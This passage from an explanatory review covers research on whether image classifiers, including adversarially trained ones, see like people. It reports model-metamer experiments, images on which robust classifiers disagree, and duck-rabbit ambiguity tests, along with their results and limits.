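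Still, the shared errors fit the finding that perturbations computed against robust networks can change what people see, though these errors are a minority. At least one judge named the right class for each of the 1,902 valid images, which were about 72% of those the network got wrong.

### Pictures that only the network finds alike

To see as people do, a network must notice the differences that people notice as well as resist small changes. A classifier that uses only a picture's average brightness is hard to mislead with small changes, because changing every pixel by at most 4 levels cannot move the average by more than 4. But it gives the same answer for a panda and a grey wall of equal brightness.

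In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such blind spots. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a photograph. From that layer on, the network processes the two almost identically, and it gives both the same label. The researchers call the result a model metamer, after the colour scientists' term for physically different lights that look identical. They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories.

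People recognised metamers from the early layers of ten ordinary networks, but many metamers from the last layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance on metamers from those layers. Neither training without labels nor training on images with altered textures solved the problem.

Metamers from every adversarially trained vision network were more recognisable to people than those from the ordinary version, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not help. People still failed to recognise many of the metamers from late layers. The 16-way choice probably also makes the networks' perception seem closer to ours than it is, since a person can often pick the right category from a badly distorted picture.

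Something about adversarial training makes networks more human-like, but a higher robustness score does not reliably indicate how much. If robustness itself caused the improvement, the most robust networks should have the most recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, however, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One blurs its feature maps before shrinking them, to prevent aliasing. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the visual area V1 and was trained with noise added to the filters' responses. People recognised the blurring network's metamers much more often.

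Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, and the task does not require every good classifier to ignore it.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks place the boundaries between categories where people do. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L). For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two confidently labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Because the generator was trained on photographs, the pictures contained object-like forms instead of static.

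The search produced 1,008 images from eight classes. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, so every image received ten answers. For each image, they chose between the two classifiers' labels, with no time limit.

| How well each source predicted a person's choice | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images made to expose it | 48.6–51.3 |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the same images | 85.0–86.8 |
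| Each of the four classifiers, on images made with other pairs | 64.6–72.0 |
| 17 further robust classifiers, average over all images | 67.3 |
| One other person, average over all images | 81.3 |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. People's uncertainty cannot explain the result in the first row. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, the four classifiers agreed with them 45% to 55% of the time. On answers that people called certain, the classifiers agreed 48% to 53% of the time, while the majority answer among other people matched more than 92% of the time. When the researchers took degrees of confidence into account, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly, and the two transformers showed no reliable match.

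The design partly explains the chance-level result. The two classifiers always gave opposite labels, so every human answer agreed with exactly one of them, and the average agreement across all four had to be about 50%. But individual classifiers could still score well above or below that average. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier scored 85% to 88%, so the other three would have had to average about 38%. In the real experiment, no classifier scored well above the others, so none of the four came close to categorizing images as people do.

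On ordinary photographs, two good classifiers mostly agree with each other and with people, even if they use quite different rules. The test is severe because its search deliberately collects images on which the classifiers confidently disagree, so at least one must be wrong about what a given person will choose.

For the same reason, the result cannot show how often robust classifiers and people disagree about ordinary images. A classifier that matched people on 999 of every 1,000 photographs could still score 50% here, because the search looks for the exceptions. People may also misjudge some images that such a search would find, but nobody can run the same search on a person.

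The 17 further classifiers allow a fairer comparison, because the researchers did not use them to make or select the images. Their agreement with people ranged from 61% to 73%. On average, it was a little over halfway between chance and the agreement between two people. The classifiers agreed with one another only 67% of the time, so their disagreement with people did not come from a shared "robust" way of seeing these pictures. The images may still be unusually hard for classifiers of this family, since two of its members had to disagree about each one.

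Neither size nor accuracy on clean images nor resistance to PGD predicted how well these 17 networks agreed with people. This may be because adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable only within a few brightness levels of its training photographs, and the generated pictures lie well outside that range. There, two equally robust networks can still have different boundaries between classes.

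The experiment included no ordinary networks, so it does not show that adversarial training fails to bring networks closer to people. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 classes, in which people usually agreed with the robust network when it and an ordinary network gave different answers. Robust networks can therefore match people better than ordinary networks do and still match them poorly. Evidence also conflicts on whether adversarial training widens a network's spatial-frequency channel. Training networks on brain activity made them more robust, but this does not mean that every method of making networks robust also makes their vision brain-like.

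### Where a duck becomes a rabbit

Pictures that nobody selected for disagreement give a gentler comparison of the boundaries. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 300 animals that lie between a duck and a rabbit. They mixed the generator's internal codes for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in proportions from 30% to 70% rabbit. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose one of the two names. The researchers turned the probabilities of eight ImageNet classifiers into simulated choices, then fitted the same kind of curve to people and classifiers. In simplified form, it is

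P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀)))

where α is the share of rabbit in the mixture, α₀ is the share at which both answers are equally likely, and β sets how abruptly the answers change.

The generator has a setting for how strictly it follows the code. At a middle value, people switched from duck to rabbit when the mixture was 48% rabbit, and the classifiers switched at 40% to 46%. This difference matters near the boundary. For a mixture with 45% rabbit, the curves imply that people would answer "rabbit" about a third of the time and ResNet-50 about 70% of the time. Classifiers also tended to switch more abruptly than people, but the size of that difference is uncertain because many of the published slopes lie outside their own confidence intervals.

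The classifiers' preference for rabbits may partly come from their labels. The researchers counted three ImageNet classes as rabbits but only two as ducks, the drake and the red-breasted merganser. Classifiers could therefore assign little probability to the duck classes when a duck resembles neither. The researchers also tested mixtures of elephant and rabbit, with 20 other people as judges. The classifiers' bias was smaller on these images, but people again stayed closer to the midpoint.

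Architecture made little difference. A vision transformer and most of the convolutional networks had similar boundaries, and CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the visual system, came no closer to the human boundary than the others did. All eight models were standard ImageNet classifiers, so the study does not show whether adversarial training would move a model's boundary towards the human one.
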